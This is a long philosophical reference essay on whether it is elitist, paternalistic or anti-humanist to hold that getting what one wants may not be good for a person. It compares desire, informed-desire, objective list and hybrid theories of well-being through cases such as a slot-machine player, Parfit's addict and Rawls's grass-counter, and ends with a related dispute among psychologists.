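# Is it elitist, paternalistic or anti-humanist to say that some desires do not benefit people?

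## What does it mean to say that getting what you want may not be good for you?

In philosophy, a person's well-being, also called welfare or prudential value, is what is good in itself for that person. A theory of well-being is an account of what it consists in, such as pleasure, friendship or getting what one wants. The last answer has been very influential. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists turned to it because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices reveal preferences. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the philosopher Heathwood quotes the economist John Harsanyi's view that when we ask what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences."

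Most philosophers who write on well-being hold that people can get what they want and be no better off. Critics call this view elitist, paternalistic or anti-humanist. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on exactly what the philosophers claim, which is easy to overstate.

### Well-being and its neighbours

The word "for" in "good for you" distinguishes well-being from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Moral goodness differs from well-being in the same way. If a woman gives a large sum to charity, her gift is morally good and benefits the people who receive it, but it may or may not be good for her. Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, compares this to the difference between being a saint and being healthy. So doubting that a desire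 benefits someone is not in itself a criticism of their character.

How good a life is for the person living it is also a different question from how admirable it is. L. W. Sumner, a philosopher who makes well-being depend on the person's own point of view, argues that a paragon of virtue, or someone who has perfected every central human capacity, might find little satisfaction in life. Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, gives the example of a lonely genius who dies without having known romantic love or an evening with drinking companions. Sumner concludes that moral and perfectionist standards have authority over a person's well-being only if that person happens to care about them. Badhwar thinks this is too quick, because the genius shows that admirable qualities are not enough for well-being but leaves open whether they are necessary. Both treat whether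 well-being requires admirable qualities as a question that needs argument, rather than one settled by the meaning of "well-being".

Well-being is different from the feeling of happiness, though the two are easy to confuse. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker imagines an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life on the case of a missing child and dies wrongly believing that she has solved it. Those years felt just as they would have if she had been right. Hedonists, who hold that well-being consists in pleasure minus pain, conclude that the failure in itself did not reduce her well-being, while their opponents think it did. Since the two sides agree about how she felt but disagree about her well-being, they cannot be using "well-being" to mean the feeling.

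The claim in dispute is that getting what you want may bring you no benefit even when nothing bad comes of it. This goes further than saying that satisfying a desire can have bad consequences, which any desire theorist can explain. Suppose a man wants a fourth whisky, gets it, and is sorry in the morning. As Heathwood points out about cases of this kind, satisfying one desire may frustrate many later ones, so that it is good in itself for the person but bad for him all things considered.

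### The man at the slot machines

Suppose a man wants to play slot machines for four hours every evening, and does. He enjoys about one of those hours and does not regret the habit. To set consequences aside, suppose also that he can afford his losses and that nobody is waiting for him at home. How much good do the four hours do him?

On the desire theory, a person benefits from getting what they desire, and from nothing else. The stronger the desire, the greater the benefit, even if the person feels no satisfaction. So all four hours are good for the man, including the three he does not enjoy, provided that he wants to play for its own sake. (If he plays only in the hope of a jackpot, most desire theorists would say that the playing is a means and does not count.) An informed-desire theory counts only the desires that a person has, or would have, with full information and clear thinking.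 On this theory, whether the four hours are good for the man depends on whether he would still want them if he vividly grasped what they are like and what else he could do with an evening. His lack of regret is some evidence that he would, but not much, since a man who has always spent his evenings this way has little to compare them with. Some theorists would count a desire only if its object really appeals to the person, and not if the person is merely disposed to pursue it. If habit alone keeps him pressing the button after the first hour, then on this view only that hour benefits him. Hedonism also counts only one hour, because he enjoys only one.

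Objective list theories hold that some things benefit people whether or not they want them. Hooker's list consists of pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He allows that innocent pleasure can have a quite trivial source, so the hour that the man enjoys is good for him even though he spends it on slot machines. The other three hours contain no friendship, significant achievement or important knowledge, and his wanting to go on playing does not in itself make them good for him. They may contain some autonomy, which for Hooker requires a range of important options, choices that reflect one's value judgements, and at least a little reflection on those judgements. If the man once thought about his evenings and decided to spend them this way, his life contains that good.

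Perfectionism is the view that people benefit from developing the capacities that belong to human nature, such as the capacity for knowledge. It can explain why knowledge or achievement should be on a list of goods. Playing a slot machine exercises hardly any of these capacities. A strict perfectionist would therefore judge the man's evenings more harshly than supporters of the other views would, because she would see little good even in the hour he enjoys.

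Hybrid theories say that something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and the person enjoys or endorses it. If a hybrid theory requires enjoyment, three of the hours do not benefit the man. The fourth benefits him only if there is something worthwhile in playing the machines, and hybrid theorists may disagree about that. Badhwar, who holds a hybrid view, thinks worth depends more on how a person lives than on particular pastimes. For her, a worthwhile life requires thinking for oneself about important matters and being disposed to seek the truth about them and live by it. She would ask less about the machines than about whether the man is honest with himself. Hooker rejects the idea that goods must be combined before they can benefit anyone.

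Several of these theories are shaped by the resonance constraint, the idea that nothing can benefit people unless they find it attractive, or would under suitable conditions. Peter Railton gave its best-known statement when he wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage the person at all. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. It would be grotesque to insist that work, family and faith are good for her all the same. Even a list theory can accommodate this constraint. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes a list (achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue) on which every item involves some wanting,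 liking or caring on the person's part, as friendship involves caring about the friend.

The constraint gives critics of the objective list only a limited defence of what the man at the slot machines wants. It rules out that opera would do him good if it would leave him cold under all suitable conditions. But it is only a necessary condition, so it doesn't imply that whatever attracts him benefits him. Fanciullo also doubts the usual formulation, which requires that the person value the thing in question. Infants, cats and dogs do not value anything in the relevant sense, yet health and happiness are good for them. And someone who spent his life eating, dancing and reading with constant enjoyment, but set no value on enjoyment, would surely be better off than someone who stared at a wall. Fanciullo would require only that the person have some positive feeling in connection with the thing.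 If the man at the machines has no such feeling for three hours out of four, then on this version those hours cannot be good for him, even if he keeps wanting them.

### Four claims

Suppose the man's sister concludes that three of his four hours do nothing for him. She might mean, or an annoyed listener might take her to mean, any of four things. The division is this reference's own, though it draws on distinctions that Clark and Badhwar make.

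1. The value claim: satisfying a given desire does not benefit the person who has it. Those three hours do the man no good.
2. The knowledge claim: someone else is better placed than that person to know this. His sister can see it, and he cannot, or not so well.
3. The advice claim: someone else may tell the person so, unasked. His sister may bring it up over dinner.
4. The interference claim: someone else may act against the desire for the person's own good. She may ask the arcade to turn him away.

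One can accept each of these and deny the next.

The value claim can be true without the knowledge claim. The man's three hours at the machine may do nothing for him, and he may be the only person who knows it. People do want things that they think will do them no good, and his sister may be unable to tell by watching whether he is bored or absorbed. Clark describes the possibilities as a scale. At one end, well-being is like pain, about which nobody can correct the person who has it, and at the other it is like a spot of paint on the forehead, which only other people can see. The value claim leaves open where on that scale the truth lies.

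Suppose the sister does know better, because every Sunday for a year her brother has told her how dull the week's evenings were, and by Monday he has forgotten. It may still be wrong of her to raise the matter. Badhwar argues that it is not presumptuous to judge that a man whose central goals are worthless is not doing well, even if he thinks he is. But it would normally be presumptuous to tell him so, just as it would be to tell a coward that he lacks moral fibre. There are exceptions, because a sister has more licence to speak than a stranger, and she needs no further licence if her brother asks what she thinks.

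Someone may be free to tell a person that he is mistaken about his own good and still have no right to interfere. Interference, unlike advice, raises the question of who gets to decide, which Clark calls political authority and distinguishes from authority about the facts. He says he has the authority to manage his own pension, though he knows far less about pensions than a financial adviser does. Equally, the fact that one person ought not to steal another's cigarettes is no evidence that the cigarettes are harmless. Clark thinks that justifying a policy of correcting people who are mistaken about their own good would require an account of the correctors' authority and of people's rights against them. It would also require either a way of weighing other values, such as autonomy, or an argument that only well-being has value in itself, as well as some reason to think the policy would do better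 than the alternatives. Fletcher writes in a footnote that even if a thing is good for you, it does not follow that others may foist it on you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person could consistently hold a highly elitist view of well-being and forbid all paternalistic interference, and that on some readings John Stuart Mill came close to doing so.

However, one can accept a later claim without accepting the earlier ones. A friend may offer an opinion without being better placed than anyone else to judge. Clark observes that a smoker who is trying to quit may know perfectly well what is good for him and still be helped by a ban on smoking in public places. If that is a good reason for the ban, we can accept it while granting the smoker full authority about his own good. Refuting the claim about knowledge would therefore not refute the claim about interference.

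### Three charges

The elitism charge is that to deny that a desire benefits someone is to rank some people's tastes above other people's. This is most naturally an objection to the value claim, since the ranking exists whether or not anyone states it. Sumner, though, is objecting to the knowledge claim when he asks who is to decide which ways of life are really valuable and suggests, with some sarcasm, "the enlightened elite" and "philosopher kings".

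The paternalism charge is that denying that some desires benefit people invites others to override or bypass a person's own choices for that person's good. This is a rough account of paternalism, and philosophers dispute the exact definition. The charge applies most naturally to the interference claim and, in a milder form, to the advice claim. It applies to the value claim only if that claim somehow leads to one of the other two.

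The anti-humanism charge is that anyone who denies that people's desires determine what is good for them denies that human beings are the source of their own good. This charge is directed at the value claim itself, so tact or restraint would not answer it. The charge can be made equally against a sister who keeps her opinion to herself and lets her brother play and one who phones the arcade.

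## Can any theory of well-being avoid saying that some desires do not benefit us?

Defenders of the value claim can answer all three charges by arguing that their critics make the same claim. People who think it condescending to deny that a desire benefits someone usually prefer a desire theory of well-being. But most desire theories also discount some desires, and if no believable theory can avoid doing so, the critics have little reason to object. The strength of this answer depends on which desires each desire theory discounts, and why.

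### Counting every desire

The simplest version of desire satisfactionism counts every desire. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends a form of it on which frustrating a desire harms a person as much as satisfying it would have helped. On this view, the value of a life for the person living it is the sum of these benefits and harms, and people can benefit from a satisfied desire without finding out that it was satisfied.

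Lukas's theory does not have to approve of every rash act, because it adds up desires over a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an angry adolescent whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. If what is best for people were whatever they most want at the moment, it would be best for the boy to shoot himself. But by firing he would lose everything that he would have wanted and got in the next sixty years. Those later desires outweigh his desire to shoot, so Lukas's theory does not need to discount it.

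Desires about remote things are harder to deal with. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger was cured. On a theory that counts every desire, the cure makes Parfit's own life go better. Lukas adds desires about the chemical composition of a distant star and about Napoleon's favourite colour having been blue, and accepts that satisfying them would benefit him. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a very similar theory against many other objections, but thinks it is probably false because of this one. A popular repair is to count only desires about one's own life, but Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, points out that this leaves out too much. If what a fan wants most is for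 her team to win, the win is surely good for her, though the desire is not about her or her life.

So a theory can avoid the value claim if its supporters accept that someone's life may go better because of the colour Napoleon liked, which most will not. But discounting such desires has little to do with elitism or paternalism. Few people would feel insulted to hear that the composition of a star makes no difference to how well their lives go, since nobody is ranking their tastes. If critics discounted only desires like these, it would be a mere debating point to say that they are no better than the people they accuse.

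### Adding up desires and ranking lives

In another of Parfit's cases, he offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, though it would become very painful if you didn't satisfy it within an hour. He gives you ample supplies, so this never happens. The injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of your days as you do now.

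An example with invented numbers shows what a theory that adds up desires implies. Suppose that on an ordinary day a woman's satisfied desires outweigh her frustrated ones by 20 points. She also wants, with a strength of 3, to live free from addiction. If she took the drug, she would want the morning injection with a strength of 10.

| Points per day | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
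| Her existing desires | +20 | +20 |
| Her desire for a life free from addiction | +3 | −3 |
| Her desire for the injection | none | +10 |
| Total | 23 | 27 |

The drug gives her a net gain of 4 points a day, or 58,400 over forty years. Her desire to be free from addiction counts only as one desire among others. The drug turns it from a gain of 3 into a loss of 3, so she loses 6 points, which any desire for the injection stronger than 6 outweighs. The theory that takes people's desires as they are therefore implies that Parfit benefits her by making her an addict, and that he would benefit her more with a more compulsive drug.

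Parfit finds this implausible, and suggests that desire theorists should count only global desires, which are about one's whole life, or a part of it considered as a whole. On this version, only the second row of the table matters. The woman prefers the life without the drug, so the drug is bad for her, however strongly she wants the injection each morning. The global version discounts more than fourteen thousand satisfied desires, but it does so because of something else she wants, not because of anyone else's opinion of addiction.

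Ranking whole lives has its own problem. Heathwood imagines that a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers and that you can divert it onto a side track, where you are the only person. You reflect that each of the five matters as much as you do, and you pull the lever. You preferred a life that ends today to a long one, so the global version implies that dying was best for you, when surely it was a sacrifice. Adding up desires gives the right answer here, because the dead satisfy no further desires, but it also implies that taking the drug is good for you. Heathwood therefore sees the two cases as a dilemma for desire theories, since each version gets one of them wrong.

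### What people would want if they knew more

A desire about one's life as a whole can also rest on a mistake. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. Few desires are more global than hers, but an informed-desire theory discounts it because she would not want to marry him if she knew what living with him would be like.

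The philosopher David Enoch doubts that a desire theorist is entitled to correct desires in this way. Checking a watch's battery makes sense only because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. But if people's desires make things good for them, it is hard to see why better-informed desires should have more authority, unless the theorist already has some independent idea of the right answers. Sobel replies that there is something independent to get right, but it is a fact about what the option would be like, not a fact about value. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers can cleanse the person's palate between flavours and vary the order without having any view about which flavour the person ought to prefer. The bride wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, which nobody can give her.

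L. W. Sumner applies a similar test to people's verdicts on their lives instead of their desires. He gives up on desires because people desire things they have not yet experienced, so they can always get what they wanted and be disappointed. Lewinsohn-Zamir, in *The Objectivity of Well-Being and the Objectives of Property Law*, quotes his conclusion that whether satisfying a desire has made someone better off is "a logically open question". On Sumner's theory, people are well off when they are happy with their lives, provided that their verdict is informed and autonomous. Suppose a woman is content because she believes that her family and friends love her, when they despise her. If she would take back her verdict on learning the truth, it is not informed. To be autonomous, the verdict must be her own, not one that others instilled in her through indoctrination or manipulation. So even Sumner,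 who mocked philosopher kings, does not simply take people's word for how well off they are, although the verdict that corrects the woman's present one is also hers.

Informed-desire theories face a harder case in John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his time counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, observes that informed-desire tests seem to exclude this desire, since one is tempted to think that the man would lose interest if he fully understood what else he could do. But that prediction may be wrong. If he understands the alternatives and still prefers to count, an informed-desire theorist ought to say that counting is good for him.

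James Griffin holds a demanding theory of this kind. According to Lewinsohn-Zamir, he thinks that a man who has all the facts and makes no errors of logic, but still makes counting grass his aim in life, is not fully informed, because he fails to appreciate what can make a life valuable. This is a different sense of "informed" from the one used in the case of the bride. She was uninformed because she was wrong about her sweetheart, whereas the grass-counter has made no mistake about grass and could satisfy Griffin only by coming to share his view of what is worth doing.

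Bruckner requires much less. He thinks that satisfying a desire benefits people if and only if they could, when asked, say something that lets others understand what they see in its object. Someone who wants to watch the sunset because the colours are gorgeous passes this test easily if he can say so. Someone who can say only that he was brought up to watch it and now does so from habit fails. The grass-counter passes if he can make others understand what draws him to counting, even if they don't think well of his hobby or want to join him.

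### Taking desires as they are

Heathwood's defence of actual desires tries to do without any such test. His 2005 paper argues that each kind of desire philosophers have called defective is either not defective or defective in a way that the theory can explain. Suppose he is thirsty and wants to drink from a river, not knowing that pollution will make him sick. Like the fourth whisky, the drink is good in itself for him but bad overall. To support the claim that it is good in itself, he compares two lives that end a few minutes later, before any sickness begins. The life in which he has quenched his thirst is better than the one in which he spends his last minutes with a parched throat. He could likewise say that getting the wedding she longed for did the bride some good, but the years of frustration afterwards did her much more harm.

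Heathwood treats desires that come from advertising similarly. He imagines watching late-night infomercials until he wants nothing more than a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. Often such a desire has vanished by the time the device arrives, and then he gains nothing, because his theory requires people to want a thing while they are getting it. But if he is glad to see the device and remains pleased with it, he is better off. He says he gives this verdict "anti-paternalistically".

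Heathwood also imagines himself in a dentist's waiting room, enjoying the Muzak as much as his twin beside him enjoys a Mozart concerto. Their desires are equally strong, and Heathwood sees no reason to call himself worse off because his music is worse. The twin may still be better off in the long run, because Muzak soon becomes boring or because a cultivated taste for Mozart grows more intense. But that difference would depend only on how much each brother will want and get.

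This is an impressive defence of the claim that having bad taste is not the same as having a life that is bad for you. Heathwood still ranks lives, though. He is willing to call some satisfied people's lives pathetic, and he says that the grass-counter's life is worse for lacking excellence, even though the grass-counter's well-being is undamaged. A critic who objects to philosophers looking down on other people's pursuits may not care much whether they do so in terms of well-being or excellence.

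Heathwood has also stopped counting every desire. In the 2019 paper he counts only desires that involve genuine attraction, and leaves out mere dispositions to pursue something, which he calls wanting in the behavioural sense. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. If the man has no enthusiasm for this, turning on radios does him no good. Heathwood thinks that Parfit's addict is probably in the same position. If so, the 10 points for the injection disappear from the table, and the woman is better off without the drug by 23 points to 17, assuming that a life free from addiction really appeals to her. If the drug does appeal to her, Heathwood accepts that it benefits her. He says that with no ill effects and an endless supply, it would be more like a new food or hobby than an addiction.

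This version discounts different desires from those a snob would discount. Heathwood describes a smoker who quits and craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month. At every moment he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is to abstain. Yet he would call it a terrible month, and Heathwood agrees, because cigarettes appeal to him and abstaining does not. The theory therefore discounts his prudent resolution and treats the craving as a genuine desire that is going unsatisfied. It also discounts some moral desires. If you leave the last slice of pizza to a friend only out of duty, while longing for it yourself, getting what you chose does not benefit you.

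Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, argues that theorists should not idealise people's desires at all, because doing so is implicitly paternalistic. He imagines a young man who is eager to become a philosopher but knows little about the career, and who gets annoyed and refuses to believe anyone who tries to tell him about it. With accurate information, he would want to be a political activist instead. An informed-desire theory like Sobel's therefore implies that activism would be good for him and philosophy would not. Lemaire objects that the young man, as he is now, cares a great deal about philosophy and doesn't care about activism. Lemaire concludes that philosophy must be good for the young man, even if it later disappoints him, because this best explains why it would be wrong to disregard his enthusiasm.

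Another possible explanation is that ignoring the young man's enthusiasm is wrong because the choice of career is his to make, whether or not he chooses well. Someone who accepts the value claim but rejects the interference claim can give this explanation. Lemaire grants that his argument has little force against people who separate what is good for someone from whether others may act on it. He addresses it to those who already hold that well-being depends on people's attitudes, and who were drawn to this view by their dislike of paternalism. His better argument against full information is that finding things out is part of what is good about many pursuits. Someone learning about wine would gain less if she began with an expert's preferences. This is a reason not to make her an expert at the start, but it does not show that she is never mistaken. Lemaire himself wants people's attitudes to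 remain open to criticism, so long as it comes from a point of view within those attitudes.

### Outside standards in law and economics

Lewinsohn-Zamir, a legal scholar, makes the most sustained case that desire theorists rely on the standards they claim to reject. Economic analysis of law usually equates welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. She argues that this approach keeps its reputation for being simple and respectful because its practitioners pass quickly over a dilemma. If they count actual preferences, they must count mistaken ones, such as that of a chain smoker who believes that smoking improves lung function. His preference is easy to correct because his error is factual. But some people who know the facts still have preferences that she thinks do not benefit them, such as a gifted person who prefers idleness to any accomplishment, or a member of the Ku Klux Klan who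 devotes himself to intimidating people of colour. An economist who corrects only factual errors must still count these preferences, and one who corrects them too is relying on a standard other than people's own preferences.

Lewinsohn-Zamir's main example is the work of the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. They say that only what is in people's minds limits what can count towards their well-being, and they reject any standard that an analyst might impose. Yet they also allow that the law might change people's preferences, for instance by teaching them to like healthier food or to be less racist, if the people would be better off as a result. Lewinsohn-Zamir doubts that they can distinguish this from imposing a standard. They probably can in the case of food, because most people who eat badly would rather not have heart disease, so the economist can appeal to something they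 already want. It is much less clear that they can in the case of racism. A racist may have his facts right, want nothing that his racism prevents him from getting, and be content. Anyone who says that such a person would be better off without his racism is relying on a view about what makes a life go well.

Some of her other examples show less. Howard Chang, another legal scholar, would ignore sadistic and racist preferences when setting policy. Lewinsohn-Zamir rightly calls this the use of an objective standard, but the standard concerns what society owes the sadist. Chang can say that hurting people benefits the sadist and that nobody should help him do it. Similarly, Kaplow and Shavell allow policymakers to give extra weight to the well-being of the worst-off, but this is a view about fairness and implies nothing about which desires benefit people.

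Lewinsohn-Zamir concludes that the difference between an acceptable preference theory and a reasonable objective one is very small and only a matter of degree. She is right that "informed" can be stretched to mean "sensible", as it is in Griffin's account. She also points out that to learn what badly deprived people would want under ideal conditions, we may have to imagine them fed, housed, educated and employed, and by then we are hardly asking the same people. But a distinction can have borderline cases and still be important. She thinks the chain smoker and the contented idler are both mistaken about their own good, but the reasons for saying so are quite different.

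### Whose standard?

Suppose a friend tells Sobel's bride that she will be miserable. If the bride comes to believe this, she has a reason of her own to call off the wedding, since she wanted to be happily married. Her friend is putting her informed judgement ahead of her uninformed one. Now suppose another friend tells the grass-counter that he is wasting his life. The grass-counter already knows what counting is like and what he is missing, so he can agree only by changing his mind about what is worth doing. This friend is putting his own values ahead of the grass-counter's. Advocates of behavioural policy depend on this difference when they promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

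The reply that critics discount desires too is therefore effective against anyone who objects to the value claim itself. Such a critic must either drop the objection or follow Lukas and accept the benefit from Napoleon's favourite colour. The reply is much less effective against a critic who objects only to outside standards. She can agree that the marriage would not benefit the bride, and that the injections would not benefit the woman who wants to be free from addiction, and still think it arrogant to tell the grass-counter that his counting does him no good. Nor does the reply show that discounting desires is acceptable, since the desire theorist and the objective list theorist may both be guilty of condescension.

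However, an appeal to people's own standards is not always modest. A critic can say "You would agree with me if you knew what I know" about opera as readily as about a doomed marriage, and the claim is hard to refute. To justify it, the critic needs evidence about what this particular person cares about. Even then, the person may not yet have the standard being appealed to. Lemaire's would-be philosopher would come to care about politics if he knew more, but it is not obvious why he should now defer to the activist he would become.

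Outside standards may overrule less than they seem to. As with the man at the slot machines, a list theorist like Hooker can accept that the grass-counter benefits from whatever he enjoys, and denies only that his wanting to count adds to the benefit. A desire theorist who accepts Heathwood's restriction would agree on the days when the man counts without enthusiasm. When the counting does appeal to him, the two theorists disagree about whether his desire adds to the benefit, and about how much good the counting does him compared with a life that also has friends and achievements.

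## Is it elitist to rank what people want?

A list theorist who thinks that the grass-counter would be better off with friends is ranking things that people might want. Critics call this elitist, though Badhwar finds the charge "somewhat obscure". It can mean that the theory makes a good life available only to gifted or educated people, that its ranking copies the tastes of a privileged class, or that it implies that people who want lesser things are themselves lesser. One of these objections can apply to a theory even if the others don't.

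### Is a good life only for the gifted?

Aristotle's account of the good life, or *eudaimonia* (translated as "happiness" or "flourishing"), excludes most people. On Badhwar's reading, he thought that nobody would freely choose a life of manual labour and that philosophers flourish most. Most people in history have had to work with their hands, so few of them could have lived well by this standard.

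Some modern lists still include things that very few people achieve. Badhwar quotes one by the philosopher Richard Arneson, which includes pleasure, deep friendship and love, and interesting work, but also "significant achievement in art or culture or systematic scientific understanding". Arneson says only that such achievements make a life better, not that a life without them is bad. A bus driver with a close family and plenty of fun may be much better off than a lonely Nobel laureate. The list would rule out a good life for most people only if no amount of love or pleasure could make up for a lack of achievement.

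Badhwar thinks objective list theories are elitist if they make a high degree of intellectual or cultural achievement essential to well-being. Her own theory requires the ability to think for oneself and seek the truth, which she says everyone capable of well-being has. Some people have more of this ability than others because of their genes or upbringing, but the same is true of happiness. Some people are born cheerful and others grouchy, and nobody concludes from this that happiness isn't part of well-being.

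One objection is that Badhwar's claim about ability covers only people who are capable of well-being. A man with a severe intellectual disability may be unable to think for himself about important matters, yet a warm bath and a familiar voice are surely good for him. If Badhwar counts him as incapable of well-being, her claim leaves him out and so does not answer the charge of elitism. She could reply that "well-being" means the highest good for a person, and that he can still have lesser goods. But then some people cannot have the highest good, which was the critic's complaint.

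Her comparison with happiness still holds despite this objection. Being unable to have something good is a misfortune, and it would be strange to conclude that the thing is therefore not good. Blind people cannot see paintings, but this does not show that seeing paintings benefits nobody. So a theory can be correct even if it implies that some people have better prospects than others, though it should not imply that most people have none.

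### Are the rankings just the tastes of the privileged?

Suppose a retired cleaner goes to bingo and a barrister goes to the opera. If a philosopher lists the appreciation of beauty among the things that benefit people, she may do so because the people she knows go to the opera. There is some historical support for this suspicion. Snow (2023), who defends an updated version of Aristotle's theory, notes that we no longer regard noble birth or good looks as essential to flourishing. Aristotle's inclusion of noble birth is easier to explain by the society he lived in than by any insight into what benefits people.

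Snow would replace these goods with clean water, adequate health care, and being and feeling safe. She would also add humility to Aristotle's virtues. Her changes show that people can correct a list without giving up the idea of one. Snow also endorses tolerance and respect for diversity, and a suspicious critic will reply that these and humility are what a liberal academic would be expected to choose, so one class's preferences have replaced another's. That may be true of humility, but hardly of clean water, which people of every class want and suffer without.

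The critic also needs to show that the rankings favour the privileged, and often they do not. On the list that Hooker discusses, the value of the cleaner's Thursdays depends on whether they contain such things as pleasure and friendship. If she laughs all evening with people she has known for thirty years, they contain a good deal of both. The barrister may be bored by the third act and there only to be seen. Philosophers also don't usually list yachts, expensive watches or membership of exclusive clubs, although many privileged people want them. Experiments on class bias could test whether people in practice rate a pastime lower because of who enjoys it.

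### Does wanting lesser things make someone a lesser person?

Advocates of *eudaimonia* have often shown contempt for people who want something else. *Pursuing Pleasure or Virtue*, a psychology paper, contrasts Aristotle with Aristippus, who thought pleasure was the goal of life whatever its source. Aristotle considered pleasure-seeking a vulgar way to live, and "vulgar" is a judgement on the people who live that way as well as on their pleasures.

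The value claim does not require this contempt. Even if bingo does the cleaner no good, that would make her a lesser person only if people's worth depended on how well their lives go for them or on what they want. Most of us reject this in other cases. For example, we do not think less of someone in constant pain, although his well-being is low. Stephen Darwall suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that what contributes to a person's welfare is what one ought to want for her sake insofar as one cares for her. If he is right, the claim that bingo does not benefit the cleaner means that someone who cared about her would have no reason to want it for her. A contemptuous person could make that claim, but it would be strange to call the claim itself contemptuous.

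Badhwar's theory is more open to the charge of elitism than Hooker's. Hooker can say that a man's pastimes do little for him without judging his life as a whole. Badhwar judges whole lives, and thinks that people with bad values lack well-being however much they enjoy what they do. She might add that everyone has the same rights, whether or not their lives are worthwhile. But a man who is told that his life is not worthwhile will find it hard to distinguish this from being told that he counts for less.

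### A dispute among psychologists

Psychologists have argued openly about elitism because they have to decide what to measure. Many study subjective well-being, which means being satisfied with one's life, often feeling good and seldom feeling bad. Others study eudaimonic well-being, which they variously define as living fully, having a purpose or developing one's potential. Ed Diener, who did much to establish research on subjective well-being, decided against the eudaimonic approach in 1984. According to Replication Index, a website about psychological research, his reason was that it assumes particular values, which may not suit every person or culture.

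In 2008, Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King published *Reconsidering happiness*, which attacked the distinction between hedonic and eudaimonic happiness. They argued that looking for something better than subjective well-being suggests elitism. They accused other works of ranking kinds of happiness, including *Happiness as achievement*, an essay by the philosopher Annas (2004). They also argued that the distinction has little support in the data, citing correlations of about 0.83 to 0.87 between measures of the two supposed kinds of happiness.

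Alan Waterman, a psychologist who had worked on eudaimonia for decades, defended the distinction. He studies a feeling he calls personal expressiveness, which people have when they develop their significant potentials and strive for excellence. In his view, activities that give people this feeling are usually enjoyable too, but many enjoyable activities do not give it to them. That would explain why the feeling and enjoyment often go together. Waterman's approach also avoids prescribing the same pursuits to everyone, since people have different potentials, and a cleaner might find hers in singing or in running the bingo club. But it still involves ranking, because someone has to decide which potentials are significant. The philosophers Valerie Tiberius and Alicia Hall observe that the account seems to contain a value judgement from the start, because it explains the feeling by appeal to excellence.

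In *Wellness as healthy functioning or wellness as happiness*, Ryan and Huta (2009) said that they liked and used subjective well-being as an indicator, but did not want the whole field to settle on it. They argued that eudaimonic ideas help psychologists form hypotheses about which goals and ways of living make people well, and notice outcomes that satisfaction leaves out. They denied that it is elitist to ask how people come to feel as they do, and called such questions good clinical practice. This is convincing for clinical work. A psychiatrist whose patient feels wonderful does not look down on him by asking whether he is in love or manic. But he came to her for help, and they probably agree about what it is to be ill. The argument is weaker for a researcher who tells contented strangers that they are not functioning well, because they may not have asked for help and may not share her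 idea of functioning well.

The sociologist Corey Keyes and Annas replied by distinguishing happiness as a feeling from well-being as the goal of a human life. This suggests an answer to the charge of elitism, because someone can think that happiness is not the whole of well-being without thinking that other people's happiness is fake or second-rate. However, Tiberius and Hall complain that Keyes and Annas dismissed the charge in a footnote without arguing against it.

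Tiberius and Hall thought that both sides had overlooked that people turn to objective theories because subjective ones have problems. They agreed that Aristotle was notoriously elitist, but pointed out that his present-day followers have rightly given up his elitism. They preferred a modified subjective theory. As Badhwar explains it, people are well off when they are satisfied with their lives by the standard of their own values, provided that those values suit their emotional nature and that they would keep them if they learned more. Such a theory can rank the cleaner's desires, but only by what she cares about.

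Badhwar objects that values could pass this test and still be worthless. A man might value getting special favours from the state, or discriminating against some group, and she says the rest of us have reason to hope he will not get the life he values. Most of us do hope so, but the harm to others is enough to explain this, whether or not he would benefit, as with the sadist whose preferences Howard Chang would ignore. Her objection is stronger in the case of a man who cares only about pleasure and harms nobody, though fewer people will share her view that his values are worthless.

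### What the correlations show

Correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 are very high for psychology. Squaring them shows that differences in one score statistically account for 69 to 76 per cent of the differences in the other. A researcher who already knows how happy people are will therefore learn rather little from the second questionnaire, at least if she uses the same measures with similar people. This is a good practical argument against treating the two scores as separate kinds of happiness.

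Still, a person can score high on one scale and low on the other. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.85, about eighteen of every hundred people in the upper half on one scale are in the lower half on the other. Even a higher correlation would not prove that the two scales measure the same thing. Among schoolchildren of all ages, for example, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age.

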